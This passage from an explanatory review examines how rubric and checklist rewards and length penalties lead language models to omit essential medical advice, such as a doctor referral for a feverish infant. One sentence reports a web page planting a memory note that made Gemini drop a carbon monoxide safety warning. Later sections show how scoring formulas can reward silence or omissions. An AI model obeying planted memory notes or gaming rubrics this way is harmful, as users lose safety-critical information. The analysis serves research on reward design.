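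The omissions were avoidable even in short answers. With the note about short answers, Gemini answered the generator question in 23 words and still told the user to keep the generator at least 20 feet from the house. When a web page had planted a stronger note in its memory, saying that the user wanted no warnings, Gemini answered only "Under an eave or awning." All five models also dropped optional items more readily than critical ones. A token penalty doesn't distinguish between the two, so protecting critical items depends on the reward model or on the policy's existing behavior.

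Cahyono tried two remedies. The first told the model never to leave out information that could change the user's decision, and to say so when it left out details. This made nearly all the omissions visible but restored much less of the missing content, and none of it for GPT-6 Luna.

The second remedy was to produce the answer in two stages. The model first lists one to three points that the user must know, using only the facts and the question. It is then given the notes about the user and writes a short answer that must include those points. For the parent, the first stage should produce "have the baby seen today" before the model is given the parent's wish for brevity. This method reduced omissions in every model, and by more than the instruction did in four of the five, but it requires one extra call to the model. Every model still omitted more than it did without the notes.

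One language model wrote the scenarios, another checked them, and Cahyono, who is not an expert in the subjects covered, reviewed them. The two judges often disagreed about whether an answer admitted an omission, so the rates of silent omission are less certain than the overall omission rates. It is also unclear how much harm the omissions would do. When GPT-6 Luna played the user and made a plan from each answer, about a fifth of its plans were harmful or uninformed, whether or not the answers had been shortened. A capable model may fill the gaps from its own knowledge, which a worried parent may not be able to do.

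None of these studies used the two-stage method in training, but a developer could follow the same order by applying a length penalty only to answers that already contain the essential items.

### Length-adjusted scores on HealthBench

Length penalties also appear in benchmarks that developers use to compare medical models. HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI test, contains 525 cases in which a model must write the next reply to a clinician. *InclusionMed* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks, reports the length-adjusted score for HealthBench Professional because length can influence automated grading.

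The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the South Korean company NAVER, sets out the adjustment:

adjusted score = rubric score − c × (number of characters − 2,000)

The maximum rubric score here is 1, and developers multiply the final average by 100. According to the report, the procedure and the values of c, the penalty per character above 2,000, come from OpenAI: 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a harder subset of the original HealthBench. On the 100-point scale, each 500 characters above 2,000 lowers the score by 1.47 points on Professional and 3.92 on Hard.

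Short answers gain a bonus, because the same rate applies below 2,000 characters. An answer of 1,000 characters gains 2.94 points on Professional and 7.84 on Hard. In the NAVER team's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 1,700 characters on Hard, and the adjustment raised its score from 38.59 to 41.21. The team's own model, KMed-31B, averaged about 4,100 characters and fell from 41.87 to 25.25, which moved it from first to third among the four models compared.

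How much missing content the bonus can offset depends on the rubric. In the parent's rubric, the positive weights add up to 10 and the referral has a weight of 5, so leaving it out lowers the score by 50 points. To regain those points, an answer would have to be about 6,400 characters shorter on the Hard scale, or 17,000 on the Professional scale. The adjustment gives no reason to drop a 200-character referral, because its length lowers the score by only 1.6 points on the Hard scale or 0.6 on the Professional scale.

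A longer rubric gives less protection. If the positive weights added up to 100 and the referral had a weight of 3, cutting about 380 characters on Hard or 1,020 on Professional would make up for leaving it out. If the rubric didn't mention the referral, omitting it would always raise the adjusted score.

The bonus can also be large compared with what a poor answer earns for its content. If S is 100 characters long, it gets 10 points for the advice to keep feeding and 14.9 for brevity on the Hard scale. Even an empty reply would get 15.7 points on that scale, assuming it neither gained nor lost points under the rubric. For comparison, Gemma-4-31B-IT, which the NAVER team built their model from, had an adjusted score of 18.50.

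The length adjustment can also change which training method looks better. The team compared two ways of using a rubric as a reward. When the judge scored each criterion separately, the policy met 89.6% of the positive criteria in training, but the adjustment cut its score on Hard from 56.19 to 3.82. When the judge gave one overall score, the policy met only 72.9%, but its answers were about half as long and its adjusted score was 31.94. The team chose the second method. Neither score shows how many of the extra criteria the second policy missed were ones a patient needed.

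## Where the standard of a complete answer comes from

Whether a rubric covers everything a person needed depends on who wrote the criteria and what they worked from. Developers have drawn on physicians, clinical guidelines, reference answers, source documents and the merged output of several models, each of which leaves different gaps.

### Physicians

HealthBench takes its standard from doctors. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which presents a similar Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians and has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points and belongs to one of five axes. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the completeness axis as covering whether an answer includes all essential information, such as steps, risks and next actions.

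HealthBench scores some omissions on axes other than completeness. It counts failing to ask a necessary clarifying question under context awareness, and failing to mention uncertainty under accuracy. A model's completeness score can therefore look better than its overall record on omissions.

Some criteria are specific to one conversation, while many conversations share consensus criteria, which physicians agreed on. Of the 5,000 conversations, 3,671 have at least one consensus criterion with a positive weight. These criteria can cover something the physician writing a rubric overlooked, but in the other 1,329 conversations, a needed item earns points only if that physician thought of it.

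Emergency referral is one of HealthBench's seven themes, which also treats unnecessary hospital referrals as mistakes. In one example, a clinician reports that a patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint and losing blood pressure despite treatment. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the clinician to call for help within the first two sentences, and deducts 10 if the answer doesn't direct them to emergency help. The assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues tested discussed fluids and clotting factor but not calling for help, so it missed the first 10 points and lost another 10 for the same omission. The deduction works like a presence-based criterion in reverse, because an answer can avoid the negative weight only by including the referral.

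Physicians wrote both the criteria and a set of answers for HealthBench, but Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubricon* that the answers don't score highly under the criteria. The physicians may have left out things that patients needed, or the criteria may require more than a good answer has to contain. The low scores fit both explanations, but a policy that outscores the physicians would be giving more useful advice only in the first case.

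The number of criteria also depends partly on convention. Zheng and colleagues settled on 30 per case, nearly three times HealthBench's median, after a pilot in which most cases needed between 28 and 32. This doesn't necessarily mean their patients need three times as much information, because one physician may write "names danger signs" where another writes a separate criterion for each sign.

### Clinical guidelines

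A guideline comes from a formal review of evidence, so it is less likely to omit something because one physician overlooked it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) built the *GAPS* benchmark around a US guideline for the most common type of lung cancer. Their software turned the guideline and related evidence into an outline and a network of clinical facts, and generated questions from them. For each question, an AI agent then searched this material, wrote a full answer and extracted criteria from that answer, with citations. The published sample has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria.

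The criteria for completeness fall into three tiers. Must-have items are the core of the answer, should-have items add qualifiers and context, and nice-to-have items add further detail. A question has on average about 12 completeness criteria and about seven criteria for unsafe content.

All five models that Chen and colleagues tested met fewer criteria at each lower tier. On factual and explanatory questions, GPT-5 included more than 80% of the must-have items but clearly fewer of the should-have items, and every model left out most of the nice-to-have ones. Chen and colleagues call this a completeness gap. Part of the gap may reflect good judgement, because a model that must keep its answer readable should drop the nice-to-have items first. The missing should-have items are more worrying, because a qualifier can determine whether a recommendation applies to the patient.

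The tiers depend on the agent that assigned them. At least one factual question and one question about a treatment decision had no must-have items, so an answer to either could leave out everything on the list without omitting anything rated essential.

A guideline also can't supply a standard for questions outside its scope. Chen and colleagues excluded patient scenarios that the evidence did not support, and only seven of the 92 questions deal with decisions that the evidence partly supports. Guidelines are therefore least likely to supply a standard for the answers given to patients with unusual combinations of problems.

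The parent's rubric also draws on more than one source. The warning behind r5 came from the NHS page for parents. NICE writes for professionals, so someone has to turn its two-hour limit into an instruction a parent can follow.

### Reference answers and source documents

Physicians and guidelines can't easily provide criteria for tens of thousands of training questions, so Gunjal and colleagues had a language model derive them from reference answers. The model classified each criterion as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. The first three cover what the answer should contain or do well, and a Pitfall criterion covers a common mistake the answer should avoid.

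Anything missing from the reference answer may also be missing from the rubric. If the reference answer to the parent looked like A, with danger signs and feeding advice but no referral, a model writing a rubric from it would produce r2, r3 and r4. It might add r1 from its own knowledge, but nothing in the reference answer would prompt it to.

Gunjal and colleagues tested how much a reference answer helps a model write a rubric. They trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench questions, using rubrics from three sources, and tested them on other HealthBench conversations. The policy scored 35.9% when the rubric-writing model had seen reference answers and 32.0% when it had not. The policy trained with physicians' own criteria scored 34.8%, which Gunjal and colleagues consider comparable to 35.9%. The physicians' criteria had no clear advantage even though the test also used physician-written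 criteria. A good reference answer may therefore be enough for a model to write a useful rubric, at least for questions like these.

For some tasks, a source document can serve as the standard. In the early experiment by Wu, Hu and colleagues, labellers used Wikipedia passages to see what an answer had left out. Jhaveri and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to clinical notes, and reward a model for recall, the share of relevant claims from the consultation that the note includes. If a consultation contains 20 relevant claims and the note includes 15, recall is 0.75.

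This kind of standard is specific to the patient, and no expert has to write it. But it covers only what somebody said. If the doctor forgot to ask about allergies, a note that doesn't mention them can still have perfect recall. The standard is also of little use for advice, because the parent's message contains the baby's age and temperature but not what to do about them.

### Several models' answers merged

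Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, tried to reduce the blind spots of any single model. Their method has three stages:

1. A model writes a draft rubric from the question, an example answer and a set of general principles. The example answer keeps the criteria from becoming generic.
2. Several different models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produce drafts in this way. A model then merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.
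3. A model studies two high-scoring answers, looks for strengths that the merged rubric doesn't mention, and turns them into further criteria.

The resulting dataset has about 110,000 questions with rubrics, covering medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. The medical rubrics average more than 30 criteria each.

To compare the method with that of Gunjal and colleagues, the team generated new rubrics for the same medical questions and trained Qwen3-14B-Base on each set of rubrics. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. Merging may not explain all of this large gain, because the new rubrics also came from more recent models and went through the third stage.

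Merging helps when one model includes an item that another omits. If every model omits the referral, the merged rubric will lack it too, and the third stage can add it only if one of the two high-scoring answers contains it.

The third stage also changes what a rubric rewards. Li and colleagues designed this stage to separate excellent answers from exceptional ones, so that strong models still have something to improve. The person may not have needed the qualities that make an answer exceptional. Once every answer in a GRPO group includes the essentials, only the remaining criteria affect the advantages, and these may reward extra detail.

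### When the standard itself leaves something out

In the parent's case, leaving out one criterion changes which answers training encourages. With all five criteria, the answers S, A, B, C and D earn 1, 5, 5, 10 and 9 points. The average is 6, so A has an advantage of −1 and training discourages it. Without r1, the same answers earn 1, 5, 0, 5 and 4 points. The average falls to 3 and A's advantage rises to +2, so training encourages A even though it never sends the baby to a doctor. B, which contains only the referral, gets the lowest score.

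There is little direct evidence on how often rubrics have such gaps, but researchers have measured omissions in answer keys, a related standard meant to list every acceptable answer to a question. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model Qwen2.5-14B a definition and an example sentence and asked for every English word with that meaning. They compared its 2,400 keys with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The keys contained only 50.7% of the words WordNet lists for those meanings, and 2,157 of the keys lacked at least one valid answer.

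Most of the missing words were ones that people and models don't use often. When the researchers trained a policy with these keys, only about 12% of its correct answers went unrewarded, because it tended to give common words, which were in the keys. Recall counts every item equally, so a standard that lacks half the items may lack much less than half of what matters, or it may lack the most important item.

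A second experiment suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the main problem. The researchers showed models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". They scored the models with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model leaves out valid words or includes invalid ones. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time, but 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fitted the rule. A model that writes rubrics may have the same difficulty. If asked directly, it might agree that a feverish six-week-old needs to see a doctor, yet leave this out when it has to list everything a good answer should contain.

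A second model asked to check the list is much better at correcting wrong entries than at filling in missing ones. Chen and colleagues took complete answer keys, either added two wrong words or removed two valid ones, and then asked models to correct the keys.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Unneeded additions per intact key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
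| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model restored more of the missing words partly because it suggested more words of every kind. Similarly, GPT-5.1 restored 64% of the missing words on the task with 15 visible words, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the keys that needed none.

The difference arises because a reviewer can see a wrong entry and reject it, but has to think of a missing entry without any prompt. A review that only removes entries makes the standard more accurate but not more complete. A physician who checks a rubric written by a model might have the same problem, although this study tested only models.

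### From answer keys to rubrics

These results apply only partly to rubrics, because gaps make an answer key too strict but a rubric too lenient. An answer key lists alternatives, any one of which is enough, so a correct answer missing from the key gets no reward. A rubric lists items that should appear together, so an answer isn't penalized for omitting an item that the rubric also lacks.

The effects on training therefore can't be used directly to estimate the harm from a rubric that lacks a referral. On the synonym task, a policy trained with the model's keys gave a word from the WordNet lists 72.6% of the time, compared with 91.1% for a policy trained with those lists. Some of the gap arises because the researchers tested the second policy against the same lists they trained it with. On a number task with exactly known answers, where the model's keys were 92.6% complete, the gap was only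 1.9 percentage points.

The models also wrote their keys in a single attempt, without time to reason. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1's F1 for listing words that fit a simple rule rose from 0.67 to 0.98, which nearly closed the gap with its judging. When the task was to write tests for code, reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.8 but not GPT-5.1. Writing a rubric is probably closer to writing tests, because the writer has to work out the requirements from a description. But developers usually give the rubric-writing model a reference answer or example answers, which should make omissions less common.

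The most transferable findings are that models recognise a needed item more reliably than they list it, and that reviewers have trouble spotting omissions. The 50.7% figure itself provides little information about rubrics.

Chen and colleagues recommend asking a model for a rule instead of a list when a rule exists. Even their smallest model was almost perfect when the task was to write a short program that checked each word. Medicine has some rules of this kind. For example, "Every child under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or more needs an assessment" implies r1, so a model that has learned this rule can derive the referral without having it stored separately. But most of what a patient needs to know can't be stated so compactly.

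### Searching a rubric for gaps

Tkachenko and colleagues built Rubricon to find and repair weaknesses in a rubric before anyone uses it. The step aimed most directly at omissions is called completeness probing:

1. A language model writes an answer that is meant to satisfy every criterion in the current rubric.
2. A separate reviewer model, which is given the question and this answer but not the rubric, lists what a good answer would still need.
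3. A final call to a model discards gaps that are irrelevant or already covered, and turns the others into new criteria.

Suppose the parent's rubric contains only r2, r3 and r4. In the first step, the model could write an answer much like A. The reviewer then reads the parent's message and this answer, and may notice that the answer doesn't include advice to have the baby seen. The third step would then produce r1.

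The reviewer may notice a gap more easily in a concrete answer that fails a particular parent than in a list of criteria, and can't be misled by a rubric that looks thorough. The method can also find an item that every existing answer lacks, which comparing good answers, as RubricHub does in its third stage, cannot. It still depends on what the reviewer knows, because a reviewer that thinks of fever in a six-week-old the same way as fever in a six-year-old will find nothing wrong.

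Rubricon probes for completeness late in building a rubric. It first writes five drafts of the rubric and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a stronger model's answers from a weaker model's. It then adds useful criteria from the other drafts, as well as criteria for any explicit request in the question that the rubric doesn't cover and for faults in deliberately weak answers. After probing for completeness, it removes criteria that seem misleading.

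To measure the effect, the researchers had eight models answer each question, then ranked the answers twice, once with Rubricon's rubric and once with a rubric written by experts. The agreement score in the table is the rank correlation between the two orders, averaged over four benchmarks covering health, finance, law, consumer advice and other subjects. A score of 1 means the orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

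| After this step | Agreement with expert rubrics | Average number of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best draft | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Adding criteria from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Covering explicit requests | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Using faults in weak answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Completeness probing | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Removing misleading criteria | 0.408 | 26.7 |

Completeness probing added 2.7 criteria per question but raised agreement by only 0.007. The step that looked for faults in weak answers contributed more. The small gain may understate the value of the new criteria, since a criterion that all eight answers fail can't change their order, however important it is. If the experts also forgot an item, adding a criterion for it could lower agreement.

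A second round of additions and removals brought the score to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. Even then, Rubricon's rankings were far from the experts' rankings. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review and improve the rubrics.

They also trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions with each method's rubrics. On 500 other questions, the policy trained with Rubricon scored 0.0315 higher on a scale where 1 is full marks, with a 95% interval of 0.021 to 0.043. That is a relative gain of 4.5% from the whole process, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from completeness probing.

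### How a repair can remove a needed criterion

The last step of Rubricon carries a risk for omissions. It removes a criterion if the weaker model's answers meet it noticeably more often than the stronger model's, using this difference:

edge = share of the stronger model's answers that meet the criterion − share of the weaker model's answers that meet it

Rubricon removes criteria with an edge below −0.10. This is reasonable if the stronger model gives better answers in every respect. But suppose the stronger model refers the baby to a doctor in two of five answers and the weaker model does so in two of three. The edge is 0.40 − 0.67 = −0.27, so Rubricon would delete r1. If the stronger model tends to explain more and refer less, Rubricon would remove the criterion that could have corrected this tendency.

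If neither model ever includes the referral, r1 has an edge of zero and passes this test. However, Rubricon chooses among the five drafts earlier, by their average edge, and r1 can lower that average. A draft with two criteria whose edges are 0.4 and 0.6 averages 0.5, and adding r1 lowers this to 0.33. Rubricon could therefore choose a draft without the referral, and the later steps would have to add r1 back.

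Tkachenko and colleagues also advise against basic criteria that any existing model would meet. Such criteria are a waste of effort for ranking models, but in training they can protect against later omissions. If every model currently tells the parent to see a doctor, r1 has no effect on the advantages. But a length penalty might later lead the policy to drop the referral from some answers, and without r1 the rubric would not reward putting it back.

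Rubricon and RubricHub complete their rubrics before training starts, so neither can adjust them to a change like this. OnlineRubrics, by Rezaei and colleagues, and DR Tulu, a system for writing research reports, revise the criteria as the policy learns. OnlineRubrics does this by comparing pairs of answers. If only one answer in a pair contains the referral, the comparison can reveal the missing criterion. If the policy has stopped making referrals altogether, an answer that contains one has to come from somewhere else, such as an earlier version of the policy or a physician.

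## How a rubric turns missing items into a score

Even when a rubric includes the referral, the penalty for leaving it out depends on whether the criterion awards points for the referral or deducts them for its absence, how the reward adds up the points, and whether the judge scores each criterion separately or the whole answer at once.

### Earning points or losing them

The parent's rubric gives 5 points to an answer that says to have the baby medically assessed today. An answer without this advice loses no points but can't earn those 5.

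A rubric can instead use a negative criterion, such as "Does not advise having the baby medically assessed today", with a weight of −5. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a HealthBench criterion of this kind for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. An answer loses 5 points for not advising the user to seek professional help if certain symptoms, such as tingling or weakness, get worse.

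The judge returns "true" for the positive criterion if the answer contains the referral, and "true" for the negative one if the referral is missing, because the answer then matches the description of the fault. If the judge treats "true" as "good", or the rubric's writer forgets the minus sign, the reward will favour the omission.

### Double negatives in the Pitfall category

Gunjal and colleagues told the rubric-writing model to begin each Pitfall criterion with "Does not mention" or "Recommends" and give it a weight of −1 or −2. But when they added up the criteria in training, they gave every Pitfall a weight of +0.9. They explain in a footnote that these criteria are worded positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer should gain points for meeting them.

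Their sample rubrics don't consistently follow either convention. One is for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. An answer meets its Pitfall criterion if it does not mention the risks of correcting the acidity too quickly. The listed weight of −1 correctly penalizes this omission, but with a weight of +0.9, a judge that read the criterion literally would reward it. The Pitfall criterion in a chemistry rubric requires the answer to avoid a certain mistake, but its listed weight is also −1, so a literal calculation would deduct a point for avoiding it.

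It is unclear how often the judge took such criteria literally. The medical rubrics contain about one Pitfall per question, and the policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench whether or not training included them. Gunjal and colleagues suggest this is because models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. Confusing wording could also have weakened these criteria, but the study did not test for it.

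Other developers explain negative criteria to the judge at length. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that correctly says smoking is harmful, judged against the criterion "fails to give the user accurate information". The right verdict is "false", because the answer doesn't have the fault. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains the same point to its judge in several paragraphs.

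*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested the effect of wording using customer support dialogues and rubrics in Korean and English. Writing a requirement as a negation lowered agreement much more with the Korean rubrics than with the English ones. In one case, the judge described the dialogue correctly but returned the wrong verdict. The paper recommends affirmative wording for Korean rubrics where possible. It also suggests a way to check for errors without expert labels, by writing the same requirement in two ways and counting how often the verdict changes, since one of the two verdicts must be wrong each time it does.

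### Two formulas for the total

Once the judge has ruled on every criterion, a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for avoided faults:

credit formula: reward = (positive weights earned + size of negative weights avoided) / (total size of all weights)

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead deducts points for faults:

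deduction formula: reward = (positive weights earned − size of negative weights incurred) / (total of positive weights)

The deduction formula can give a negative result, which the paper clips to zero. In the parent's rubric, the positive weights add up to 10 and the only negative weight is −2, so the credit formula divides by 12 and the deduction formula by 10. The table adds two more answers, an empty one and one that only gives a medicine dose.

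| Answer | Credit formula | Deduction formula |
|---|---|---|
| Dose only | 0/12 = 0 | −2/10, clipped to 0 |
| Empty | 2/12 = 0.17 | 0/10 = 0 |
| S (keep feeding only) | 3/12 = 0.25 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| A (no referral) | 7/12 = 0.58 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| B (referral only) | 7/12 = 0.58 | 5/10 = 0.50 |
| D | 11/12 = 0.92 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| C | 12/12 = 1 | 10/10 = 1 |

Under the credit formula, an answer can earn points by saying nothing. The empty answer scores 0.17 because it doesn't give a dose, and two-thirds of S's score comes from the same omission. This credit grows as a rubric adds negative criteria. If the negative weights also added up to 10, an empty answer would score 0.5.

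The choice of formula can change a model's scores considerably. Mahmoud and colleagues scored the same HealthBench answers with both formulas, without clipping the deduction formula. Training raised the policy's score from 0.212 to 0.308 under the deduction formula (a 45% relative gain) and from 0.474 to 0.539 under the credit formula (14%).

However, the credit for silence doesn't by itself encourage the policy to say less. For any one prompt, the two formulas are related by a fixed rule, as long as nothing is clipped:

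credit score = (P × deduction score + N) / (P + N)

P is the total of the positive weights, and N is the total size of the negative weights. N is the same for every answer to a prompt, so the formulas rank the answers in the same order. In GRPO, the formulas give each answer an advantage with the same sign, and dividing by the spread of the rewards makes the advantages identical across formulas. The credit matters more when developers compare scores between prompts or keep only answers above a fixed score.

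Under both formulas, negative criteria can encourage silence in another way. An answer that says nothing about medicine avoids the penalty in r5, and so does one that correctly warns the parent not to give paracetamol. The warning earns nothing extra, but the judge might mistake it for dosing advice and deduct 2 points. Leaving medicine out is therefore safer for the policy, unless another criterion rewards the warning.

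The table also shows that both formulas give A and B the same score. A's danger signs, thermometer instructions and feeding advice are together worth 5 points, the same as B's referral. Adding up points lets smaller items make up for a missing essential one. Some developers therefore group criteria so that an answer must meet all of them to earn the group's points. The section after next covers this method.

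### How wording and clipping interact

Scoring the referral as both a positive and a negative criterion breaks the tie between A and B, but rewriting it as a negative criterion alone doesn't. HealthBench used both forms for emergency help in the haemophilia case described earlier. The next table applies the deduction formula to the parent's answers, before clipping.

| Answer | Referral earns 5 | Omission costs 5 | Both |
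|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| S | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With both forms, the referral changes the score by 10 points rather than 5, so B scores above A. Doubling the positive weight would have a similar effect without the double negative.

In the middle column, clipping raises the scores of S and the empty answer to zero, which is also the score of A and B. If a GRPO group contained only these four answers, every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the group, even though B includes the advice to take the baby to a doctor and S omits it. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by using the deduction formula without clipping.

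Accounts of HealthBench's own scoring differ on whether negative scores are clipped before averaging. Ravichandran and colleagues clip the score of each answer, so a negative score becomes zero. According to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), a single conversation can have a negative score, which then counts towards the average. Clipping each answer removes the difference between a very negative score and a zero, which can raise the average. For example, two conversations that score −0.4 and 0.6 average 0.3 if each is clipped first, but 0.1 without clipping.

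### One verdict per criterion or one for the whole answer

Both formulas use explicit aggregation, in which the judge rules on each criterion and a weighted sum combines the verdicts. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

With explicit aggregation, the weights determine what an omission costs. Gunjal and colleagues set them by category: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. Under their guidance for rubric writers, a criterion with a weight of 5 is Essential, 3 is Important and 1 is Optional. The referral would therefore be Essential, the danger signs Important, and the other two positive criteria Optional. If r5 earns credit when the answer avoids the fault, the scores are:

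A = (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9) / 3.2 = 0.69

B = (1.0 + 0.9) / 3.2 = 0.59

The answer without the referral now scores higher. The category weights reduce the gap in value between the referral and the other items, since an Essential item is worth only 1.4 times as much as an Important one.

In general, though, changing the weights may have little effect on how well a rubric identifies the better answer. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts the same and changed only how they were combined. Neither weights nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved accuracy. With one of the judges, adding weights to a flat list raised accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points. An average over many comparisons can still hide cases like A and B, where the weights decide whether training favours the referral.

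With implicit aggregation, nobody sets in advance how much an omission lowers the score. A judge that gave the "Essential" label heavy weight might rate A at 3, while one that counted the items might rate it at 7. The judge can also consider faults that the rubric doesn't list, such as padding, and may infer from context that a badly worded Pitfall describes a mistake. But a developer can't tell from a rating of 6 which item was missing, and on a ten-level scale, omitting a minor item may not change the rating.

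*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues that a single verdict dilutes each criterion. If a judge compares two answers on ten equally weighted criteria at once, the referral accounts for only a tenth of the weight, and differences in style or structure can outweigh it. The paper informally estimates the dilution to be on the order of 1/K² for each of K criteria, or about 1/100 for ten. It proposes rewarding one criterion at a time. Explicit aggregation solves only part of the problem, because the judge considers the referral separately but the policy still receives a single total.

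The choice also affects what policies learn to include. In the NAVER team's comparison described earlier, separate verdicts led to better coverage but much longer answers.

### What training with rubrics achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained separate policies on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge the answers. They compared both kinds of aggregation with two rewards that used no rubric. For one, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 (a Likert rating). For the other, it also had a reference answer.

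Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Its relative gains over the plain Likert rating were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. GPQA-Diamond isn't graded with a rubric, so the policy had learned more than how to satisfy one. Explicit weights make the reward easier to interpret, but Gunjal and colleagues found that they could be hard to tune.

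The advantage over the rating with a reference answer was much smaller, which suggests that the reference answer provides much of the benefit. The two rubric-free rewards in their smaller HealthBench experiment, shown here beside the rubric scores given earlier, support this:

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain Likert rating | 23.9% |
| Likert rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
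| Implicit aggregation, rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Implicit aggregation, rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points. Turning the reference answer into a rubric added another 4.2.

The benefit also varied with the judge. When Gunjal and colleagues repeated the medical training with four different judges, the rubric's advantage over the plain rating ranged from 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter one.

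In another experiment, they varied the rubric. Using only the Essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%. The first result is unsurprising, since HealthBench also gives points for less important items. The second suggests that telling the judge which items are essential didn't help. But a seemingly identical setup elsewhere in the paper scored 35.9% instead of 37.2%, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

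None of these scores isolates omissions, but a test of the judges comes closer. Gunjal and colleagues had a model worsen 3,027 HealthBench answers that clinicians had approved. Its instructions suggested several ways, including removing safety warnings or advice on when to seek medical help. Judges of every size preferred the original answer more often when they had a rubric, and the smaller judges improved most. The model could also add inaccuracies or make the answer less clear, so the result doesn't show how much better the judges became at noticing omissions.

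### From checklist scores to preference pairs

A checklist can also produce preference data. Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, start from the idea that a requirement is anything whose absence would make an answer fail. They call their method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback:

1. Four small models answer the user's instruction, and a larger one, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes a checklist of the ways in which such answers could fail. It gives each item an importance from 0 to 100.
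2. The policy writes two answers to the same instruction.
3. The larger model scores each answer on each item from 0 to 100. It does this 25 times, and the researchers take the average. For exact requirements, such as including a certain word, a program also checks the answer.
4. The weighted average of the item scores decides which answer is better.
5. The researchers keep the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item and train the policy on them with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other without a separate reward model.

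Viswanathan and colleagues define an answer as acceptable only if it meets every requirement, but the weighted average lets high scores on some items make up for missing ones. Suppose the parent's checklist has importance weights of 100, 60, 20 and 20 for r1 to r4. The judge gives A 95 on each of its three items, B 90 on the referral, and 0 for everything missing. A then averages 47.5 and B averages 45. The filter would probably keep the pair, because the answers differ by 90 points on the referral, and the policy would learn to prefer A, which leaves the referral out.

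*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes another complication of scoring items from 0 to 100. Even if a judge can tell which answer meets each criterion, the gap between the scores for meeting and missing it may be larger for some criteria than for others. For example, if a missing referral lowers its item's score from 90 to 60, the answer's weighted average falls by 15 points. If missing danger signs lower their item's score from 95 to 15, the average falls by 24 points, even though that item has a lower weight.

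Turning scores into pairs also discards the reason for each preference, since a preference label records only which answer won. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the verdicts on individual criteria show which answer wins but can't be recovered from the winner alone.

### A universal criterion against off-topic content

In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that the policy sometimes wrote a general overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. So they added the same item to every checklist and gave it the maximum importance of 100. They used it to check whether the answer addresses the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and whether its tone suits the context.

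In the parent's case, this could reverse the order of C and D. If every item an answer contains scores 100, C averages 100 and D averages 90. If the judge instead scores the universal item by the share of statements that are both needed and correct, which is 30% for C and 75% for D, C's average falls to 77 and D's to 85. D then wins although it doesn't explain how to take the temperature. The universal item's penalty for padding can therefore outweigh the penalty for a small omission.

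### Results of checklist feedback

Viswanathan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with preference pairs from several sources and tested it on five benchmarks. On IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions on things like format, checklist feedback raised the average score from 77.3 to 78.6, while every other method lowered it. The table gives the results on the other four. InFoBench measures the share of requirements met, and FollowBench measures how often an answer meets all of them. The last two measure how often the model's answers beat those of a version of GPT-4.

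| Source of the preferences | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
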